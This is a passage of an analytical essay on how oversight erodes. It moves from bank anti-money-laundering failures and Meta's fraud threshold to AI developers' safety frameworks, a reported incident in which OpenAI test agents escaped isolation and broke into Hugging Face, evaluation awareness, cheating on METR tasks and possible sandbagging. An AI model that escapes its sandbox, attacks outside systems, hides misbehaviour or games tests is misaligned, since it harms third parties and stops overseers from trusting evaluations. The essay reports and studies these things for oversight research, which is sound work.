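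But the status covered only alerts the software had raised. Since about 2011, the automated system had not screened domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries wages and bill payments. It also left out most cheques and several other kinds of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it missed 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) gives the 92% and the $18.3 trillion together, which can suggest that 92% of the money went unmonitored.

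By these figures, an average unscreened transaction was worth about $1,250 and an average screened one about $5,000. Concentrating on large payments can be a reasonable use of a limited budget, but TD had not systematically reviewed these exclusions since 2008. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for the domestic transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed a way to monitor them, but an executive rejected it. Other employees brought up the gap again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

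TD monitored some payments using rules that had almost no chance of flagging them. In 2017 it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. In 2020 it added Zelle to two existing rules for wire transfers, which raised an alert only when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle's limit for personal customers was $10,000 in 30 days, so an alert was practically impossible. Executives nevertheless told the OCC in 2021 that they were monitoring Zelle. TD's monitoring of Zelle is a clear example of a problem that Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Unsafe at any AUC*, where organisations continue risk management activities that no longer reduce risk.

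Other decisions let monitoring shrink but not grow. When staff wanted to update the list of countries that needed extra attention, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. According to FinCEN, this meant that staff could remove countries that were no longer high-risk but couldn't add new ones.

After another American bank settled with prosecutors in February 2018, a senior TD executive told colleagues that the other bank had ignored or discontinued its tests below the threshold. The U.S. Department of Justice does not name that bank, but the date and the facts fit U.S. Bancorp. The executive assured colleagues that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each of its own thresholds. But TD had by then effectively stopped such tests, citing other priorities and limited resources, and over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 rules.

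In August 2023, while preparing to replace its software, TD found that the new system would screen far more payments than the old one. Between then and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations comparing the two systems, one of which put the coverage gap at $220 billion a month. FinCEN found that TD began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gap. The bank then nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff within six months.

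Criminals had found the weakness much earlier. One launderer, known to TD's staff as David, tried many banks and moved most of his money through TD because its policies were the most permissive. His network put about $474 million through the bank in just over three years. An adversarial model could similarly use whichever channel its developer had left unmonitored.

TD agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to resolve the criminal case and to accept an independent monitor for three years. The sanctions also cap the assets of its American banking subsidiaries at US$434 billion, according to Investment Executive. The cap stops the business from growing further, so it is a more fitting penalty for a bank that had let its business outgrow its monitoring than a fine, which takes back part of what the company saved.

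### Meta's 95% rule

The evidence about Meta comes from a news investigation, so it is weaker than facts a company has admitted in court. The November 2025 Reuters article *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* drew on internal company documents. It reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. If the systems were less certain but an advertiser was still a likely fraudster, Meta charged it more for ads as a deterrent.

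Suppose that the systems' scores are accurate and that 100 advertisers each score 90%. About 90 of them are fraudsters, and Meta bans none of them. More generally, let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm done by leaving a fraudster on the platform, and *C* the harm done by banning an honest business. A ban does more good than harm if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The two sides are equal at *p* = 95% when *C* is 19 times *H*, so a 95% threshold makes sense only if banning one honest business is about as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters on the platform. This could be true if the business is a small shop that depends on Facebook for its customers and the fraudsters rarely find a victim. It is less plausible if the fraudsters take people's savings. The company choosing the threshold also bears little of *H* and earns money from both honest and fraudulent advertisers.

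Reuters reported a second limit, on lost revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. According to another document, the ads most likely to be scams brought in about $7 billion a year. If half of that came in those six months and the limit was strict, the team could have given up less than 4% of that half-year revenue. The real effect would have been milder, because honest advertisers can buy the space that banned ones leave. Still, like U.S. Bank's quota, such a limit does not loosen when there is more fraud to stop.

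Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view, and that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Reuters had also reported an internal estimate that about 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024 would come from scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate rough and said it included many legitimate advertisements, but he did not supply a better one. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. That is encouraging, though user reports miss the scams that people don't recognise.

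Meta's staff had evidently kept measuring the problem, unlike the two banks' staff. They estimated that users saw 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day. Measurement let Meta set targets, and it planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025. But measurement alone did not lead Meta to act as soon as its systems flagged likely fraud. No court or regulator had ordered Meta to change the threshold when Reuters published its report.

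### When cost is a good reason

A compliance manager could fairly object that every threshold reflects cost, because somebody has to read each alert and most alerts are false. When U.S. Bank rechecked its payments, it produced only about one report for every 11 new alerts. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that TD failed to report at about $1.5 billion. That is roughly $1 for every $12,000 of the $18.3 trillion in unscreened payments, although the periods differ and nobody can count undiscovered suspicious payments. A bank that investigated everything would waste nearly all of its effort and exhaust its investigators.

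Fewer alerts can therefore mean better monitoring. In 2019 a consultant told TD that some of its rules had outdated settings, which produced so many alerts that staff couldn't concentrate on the riskiest customers. Retuning those rules would have saved money and probably helped staff catch more crime.

False alarms also harm the people wrongly flagged, but how much depends on the company's response. A customer may never know that an investigator read and dismissed a payment, but one whose account the bank closes may be unable to pay the rent. A company can therefore investigate on weak suspicion and require much stronger evidence before punishing anyone. FinCEN notes that banks can often manage a suspicious customer through closer monitoring or restrictions instead of closing the account. Similarly, Meta could ask an advertiser with a score of 80% to prove its identity before placing another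 advertisement. The risk to honest businesses is a good reason to be nearly certain before banning an advertiser, but a poor reason to do little until then.

So we can't tell a justified change from erosion by cost alone. Suppose two banks each raise a threshold and cut their alerts by 30%. At one, investigators first examined 300 of the alerts that would disappear and found that three deserved a report. The bank records this, tells its regulator and keeps sampling below the new threshold so that it can reverse the change if the rate rises. The other bank raises its threshold because two investigators have left. The banks' monthly figures may look the same for a long time, but only the first has evidence of how many reportable cases it is missing.

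The standards that U.S. Bancorp accepted in its settlement are similar. Managers should test alert thresholds and document why they suit the bank's risks, someone independent should validate the system, and staffing should reflect the risk and volume of transactions. U.S. Bank's early decision to move investigators to more productive rules might have met these standards if the bank had stopped there, but its decision to end the tests could not have, because the results had already shown the harm. Staff also kept the reason out of the minutes, which is a further sign of erosion. At TD, the sign was that managers would approve changes in only one direction.

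An AI developer can apply the same check when it adjusts a monitor to interrupt honest work less often. The developer can keep reviewing a random sample of the actions that the old settings would have stopped, and publish how many were harmful. This is much less burdensome than restoring the old settings, and it would show whether the adjustment had reduced false alarms or weakened protection.

### What prosecutions leave out

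None of this shows how common the practice is. Prosecutors choose the worst cases they can prove, and Reuters wrote about Meta because it had obtained documents. Banks that raised their thresholds for good reasons don't appear in court, and neither do banks that weakened their monitoring and were never caught. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to examine a random sample of companies, including their tests below the threshold, though companies that have stopped testing would have few results to examine.

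The law also skews the published cases towards people who saw a warning and carried on, because FinCEN can impose penalties like these only for wilful violations, which here include reckless disregard and wilful blindness. In Rasmussen's account of drift, by contrast, many people make small savings without anyone seeing the combined effect. The vendor's suggestion of a fixed number of alerts in 2004 looks like the start of such a drift, and if nobody had later tested below the line, there might have been no memo proving that the bank knew.

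## Competition among AI developers and the upkeep of oversight

A bank saves money by monitoring less, and an AI developer can save time as well. That time matters a great deal to a company that expects most of the reward to go to whoever is first. AI developers may therefore have a stronger motive than banks to let oversight weaken, but the evidence from 2026 on whether they are doing so is mixed.

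### A model of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The companies believe that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Each divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

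A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose there are *n* equal companies, and each company's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. If the winner spent 30% of its resources on speed, there is a 30% chance that its system causes a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every company 1. No company can then do better by changing its own plans if all of them spend this share on speed:

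(*n* − 1) / (3*n* − 1).

| Companies | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Average result for each company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With five companies, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out still suffers if one of the other four causes a catastrophe. Its average result would be −0.27, compared with −0.14 if it stayed in the race, so it keeps racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find in their own model that, above a certain number of companies, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

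University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds everyone eases the pressure on each company. A promise by one company can also help if its rivals believe it. In the two-company race above, suppose one company convincingly commits to spending only 10% on speed. The other then does best by cutting its share from 20% to about 15%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 13%. Both companies do better on average, although the one that made no promise gains far more.

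The model's conclusions about competition depend on assumptions that may not hold. One is that speed and safety compete for the same resources, but some oversight also improves the product, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Another is that the total pool of resources is fixed, so dividing it among more companies raises the risk, but a new AI company usually brings new money from investors. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power might therefore reduce the risk when there are many companies and increase it when there are few.

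### Promises that depend on rivals

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will require as their models become more capable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 considered a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

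OpenAI's version was among the most explicit. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the last one ties its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI audited 10% of its agents' work and a rival audited 2%. OpenAI could cut its audits to 3% and still be more protective than the rival. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 30 bad edits, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 92% to 52%. OpenAI would still have to show that the cut did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it would be hard to show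 that honestly with those figures.

The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. The argument has some force for misuse, though criminals may not know which model has the weakest safeguards. It has much less force for misalignment, because each company's model adds its own risk. If one company's model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second such model raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. Williams and colleagues note that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

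A company would also have to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, often without knowing what they are. Several companies could each weaken their safeguards slightly, in ways that seemed justified, possibly without anyone noticing how much the total risk had grown. A clause that permits this gives managers a ready justification when a rival is about to overtake them, though the clause's existence is not evidence that any company has used it.

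Anthropic has loosened its commitments over several revisions. In 2023 the company said it might relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only after consulting government authorities. From October 2024 it could also relax them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company now promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

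Each version looks fairly close to the one before, but the last is very different from the first, as with the greasing intervals before the Alaska Airlines crash. But Anthropic published its revisions, so outsiders could see the change and object to it.

Anthropic argued in 2025 that if another developer had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to the risk. The 2026 wording of its pledge fits that reasoning, because a company level with its rivals can't delay dangerous AI for long by stopping alone. But the pledge now no longer applies when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. In the economists' model, such a pledge gives a close rival little reason to slow down.

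At about the same time, Anthropic resisted commercial pressure on another matter by refusing to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. A rival had taken the business, as a pessimist about competition would expect. But Axios also reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart over the following days, so refusing a customer on principle can attract others.

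### How risky practice comes to seem normal

A company can keep its promises word for word while its everyday practice gets worse. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are prone to this. They take the idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. A known danger can become acceptable without anyone weighing lives against money, as it did for the people who approved the launch, who sincerely believed it was safe.

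Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people urging caution have to prove that something is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance, so an organisation treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy occurs when an organisation's divisions and reporting lines keep a warning from the people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything. Independent oversight erodes as inspectors come to trust, or depend on, the companies they inspect.

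Two of their cases illustrate the last two mechanisms. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, operators had come to handle small anomalies informally. Nobody reported or analysed these anomalies systematically, so the operators' knowledge never reached people with the authority to change anything. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the FAA, the aviation regulator. When FAA engineers raised concerns, FAA managers overruled them.

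All three of the paper's cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often the same mechanisms do no harm, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Their evidence about AI companies is thinner. They point to safety researchers who left and complained publicly that products had come before safety, and to developers that write, run and enforce their own safety tests. A resignation shows that someone disagreed with the company's priorities, but not necessarily that managers ignored a particular warning. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 provides a more detailed test.

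### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, about 1,200 agents were on the shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

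OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

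The first people to see the problem saw it about six weeks before the break-in. That left plenty of time to act, but no effective decision followed. The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, which is very close to structural secrecy. Rasmussen's condition that errors be observable is of little use unless the person who sees an error can stop the work or reach someone who can.

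Production pressure is harder to identify. The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June may have been reluctant to interrupt it, or they may not have understood what the alarm meant. They also had an innocent explanation, since an evaluation of hacking ability will inevitably produce activity that looks like hacking. A monitor may need to be most sensitive to trespassing in the tests where suspicious behaviour is routine.

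Most of this history comes from OpenAI. The company brought in two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they spent a total of six days on site. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. Redwood Research says that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is still fairly credible, because the company had little reason to invent them, but its reassuring claims deserve more caution.

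### Why the monitors were not running

OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the gap in monitoring to its historical concentration on coding rather than research. In its August post on pacing development, the company says it had directed monitoring to the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", as quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He was explaining why the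 company was raising its safety requirements, and the quotation doesn't mention monitors, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI left them off because it had underestimated the models.

The two explanations may be connected. A company that believes its agents can't escape a test environment has little reason to watch them closely inside it. That is a plausible inference, but the reason OpenAI gives is its ranking of risks.

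OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. This was reasonable, since a safeguard that blocks hacking would hide the ability to hack, but it made the models more dangerous during testing than they would ever be for customers. OpenAI later estimated that its standard instructions and setup for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems in this evaluation. The reason for removing safeguards doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches, because watching an agent wouldn't stop it from showing its full ability.

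The gap in coverage at TD Bank is the closest match to OpenAI's failure among the ways that monitoring weakened at the banks. But a TD executive had rejected a proposal to close part of that gap, whereas OpenAI describes a ranking of risks that proved wrong. OpenAI's failure is more innocent, although a company that had to choose what to monitor had presumably decided not to pay for monitoring everything.

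It also differs from the drift Rasmussen described, in which people gradually change how they work. OpenAI could have kept its testing practice the same and still come closer to an accident, because the models it was testing were getting better at escaping. When a hazard is growing, an organisation has to keep improving its safeguards to maintain its margin of safety.

OpenAI has since widened its monitoring considerably. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond quickly, which would give staff one fewer opportunity to hesitate.

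OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but the company used hindsight during its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The claim is therefore better evidence of how they would handle a repeat of the incident than of how they would handle something new. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders decided to let the evaluation run.

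### More work to review

Monitoring every workload can produce more false alarms than staff can handle. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection, because recognising misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. As with intrusion detectors, the seriousness of this problem depends largely on the false alarm rate. Suppose a company checks 5 million records a month and each false alarm takes half an hour to dismiss. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 record in 10,000, false alarms take 250 hours of staff time a month, which two people could manage. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, they take 2,500 hours, or the work of about 16 people. Küsters's conclusion is too strong at the lower rate but reasonable at the higher one.

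A single incident can also produce more text than a team can read. The Hugging Face agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the investigation that Jackson and Ford describe. At 30 seconds each, one person working 40 hours a week would need almost 15 weeks to read them. Investigators therefore need software to search and summarise the record, and that software is often another language model.

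Ordinary work is growing as well. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. If Anthropic's staff were still writing as much code as before, the total would now be about five times as large, and a review team of the same size could check only about a fifth of it as closely. The real increase may be smaller, because people who use Claude probably write less code themselves. Some of them may also spend the time they save on reviewing. The 80% figure is Anthropic's own, but it suggests that a fixed audit budget could quickly come to cover a smaller share of an AI company's work. To notice the decline, someone has to track the share of work that is reviewed, with a separate figure for the riskiest work.

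### Pauses and a shelved release

The best evidence against steady erosion of oversight is that developers have stopped some of their most valuable work. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

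For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reward-based training of its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run was on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, while the company continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

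This may have been resistance to competitive pressure or correction after a failure. A company resists pressure when it follows a costly rule before anything has gone wrong, and corrects itself when an accident has made the danger obvious and carrying on has become embarrassing or expensive.

OpenAI's August pause looks partly like resistance to competitive pressure and partly like a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The company had written its rule about critical capabilities beforehand, its own evaluations triggered the rule, and Astra had played no part in the attack. But OpenAI announced the pause only 18 days after it had connected its agents to the attack, and its August post names the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underlined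 their urgency. Nobody can know how strictly OpenAI would have applied its rule without the attack.

The rule also did not delay Astra for long. On 1 September, 25 days after saying that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities, OpenAI concluded that Astra had them and that the new safeguards were sufficient to release it soon. This doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed. The rule was meant to make OpenAI add protection, and the company did so. Access to the most advanced hacking abilities would remain limited, and OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But it is much easier for a company to keep a rule that delays a release by a few weeks than one that makes it fall behind its competitors.

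Anthropic's pause looks more like correction. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

The strongest evidence that developers can resist competitive pressure is GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that OpenAI had planned to release in October. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI appears to have given up a product launch because of test results, before the model had harmed any customer. However, its agents had caused a very public accident that summer, and it already had Astra to sell. A model that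 exceeds its authority is also a poor product, so the commercial cost of holding it back may have been modest.

Correcting a failure is still valuable, and the Hugging Face incident showed some of the harm weak oversight can do. But the effect may fade, as the effect of a safety campaign does. By September OpenAI was already planning to adjust Astra's safeguards so that they interrupted customers less. That may be sensible if OpenAI, unlike the two banks, keeps testing what the new settings miss. A developer would give stronger evidence that it can resist competitive pressure if, with no recent accident, it held back a dangerous model while a close rival released one.

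## How evaluations of control can mislead

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model tried to defeat them. Before relying on AI control, a developer can run such a test by asking people to attack the safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* frames the question as whether a developer's agents "could get away with serious harm without being caught". This question is about what the agents could do, so the testers don't have to find out what the agents want.

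Such a test is meant to show that safeguards that withstand a determined attack will also withstand the deployed model. This follows only if the attackers are at least as capable as the model, the test conditions match those of deployment, and the developer later uses the same safeguards. Otherwise, the safeguards could pass the test and still fail in deployment.

Passing an evaluation can also be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and the safeguards stop them all. By the rule of three, the testers can be 95% confident that an attempt has no more than about a 1% chance of success. But a deployed model that makes 100 attempts could then have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The risk stays near 1% only if the company catches the first failed attempt and withdraws the model.

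Evaluation results also go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the March conclusion may no longer hold by the autumn.

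### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test wouldn't have exposed this, because the cars would have passed again. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, but a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

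OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines how this awareness grew in o3, one of the company's reasoning models. During part of the training meant to make o3 more capable, the rate at which it wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. The rise came before any safety training, and the training tasks didn't include alignment tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI had first reported the rise in September 2025.

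The awareness did not make o3 better behaved at that stage. In many of the tests, its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose. The effects of later training are harder to interpret. In one test that tempted the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% by release, while reasoning about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the difference.

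Newer models often show awareness that they are being evaluated. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized". Apollo Research found expressed awareness in 41.1% of its samples from OpenAI's Astra at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting what models write gives only a lower bound on how often they are aware.

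How much evaluation awareness distorts results depends partly on how often it occurs. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that models expressed awareness in about 3% to 6% of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point (6% of 18). If half the runs were affected, as Apollo's highest figure for Astra might suggest, an 18-point difference would add nine points.

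Models that suspect they are being tested don't always act more cautiously. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models on hazardous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but across the study such suspicion didn't seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model suspected a test in which it was supposed to refuse, then decided that it was probably supposed to follow the instruction, and did so.

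Comparisons like these can't show causation, because some kinds of task may be both easier for models to recognise as tests and easier to do safely. An intervention provides stronger evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed awareness of being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some tests designed to elicit misbehaviour.

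### What awareness does to the Astra results

In one OpenAI test, Astra never attacked the forbidden targets that OpenAI had planted near very hard problems. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the test was contrived and that Astra probably recognised it as a test, since at least half the time it reasoned about how it would be graded. But according to OpenAI, most of that reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the planted targets and still attacked them in more than half its runs, so recognising a trap doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. The objection still weakens the result, because Astra might have recognised the trap without saying so in its reasoning.

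OpenAI also checked for awareness in its simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra drew fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol but expressed awareness more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed any awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer of these flags. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness could explain some of it.

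A control evaluation may mislead if the model deliberately does badly when testers ask it to attack the safeguards, which is known as sandbagging. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. His concern deserves attention because of his job, but the quotation gives no evidence that Astra was doing so.

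GPT-5.6 Sol openly cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In its June evaluation of the model, METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, but said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra, released less than three months later, did misbehave much less in OpenAI's tests. By METR's reasoning, Astra may be better aligned or better at hiding misbehaviour. METR also says that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle such a question, because settling it would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

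### What the testers can manage

A model that hid nothing could still pass if the testers ran out of time. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and it could run a version with visible reasoning at high volume on only two of them. Because the testing period was short and the rates of awareness were high, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment.

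Suppose a testing team has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular weakness. The team has a 27% chance of finding it in three days and a 96% chance in thirty. A model in daily use for months has many more chances to find it, especially if many copies are running.

Limited access also constrained Apollo. It couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's rate of expressed awareness with the older GPT-5.5's. Information from the developer can fill some gaps. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist about GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. But those answers help only if OpenAI knew its own systems well and reported them accurately. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed failures that staff later found in use.

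The people who do this work are also in short supply. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, and that they are struggling to build tests fast enough and to read and answer developers' safety claims.

Developers can use AI models for some of the testing, but these checks may also fail together. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The post says this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

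### One model, three measurements

To judge whether the attackers in a control evaluation were capable enough, a developer needs to know how capable the model is. METR's attempt to measure Sol shows how uncertain the answer can be. METR gave Sol more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It used the results to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that Sol completes half the time.

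Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
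| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | METR's summary gives none |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is partly why the middle interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's results from other tests and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

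The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a scoring rule. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

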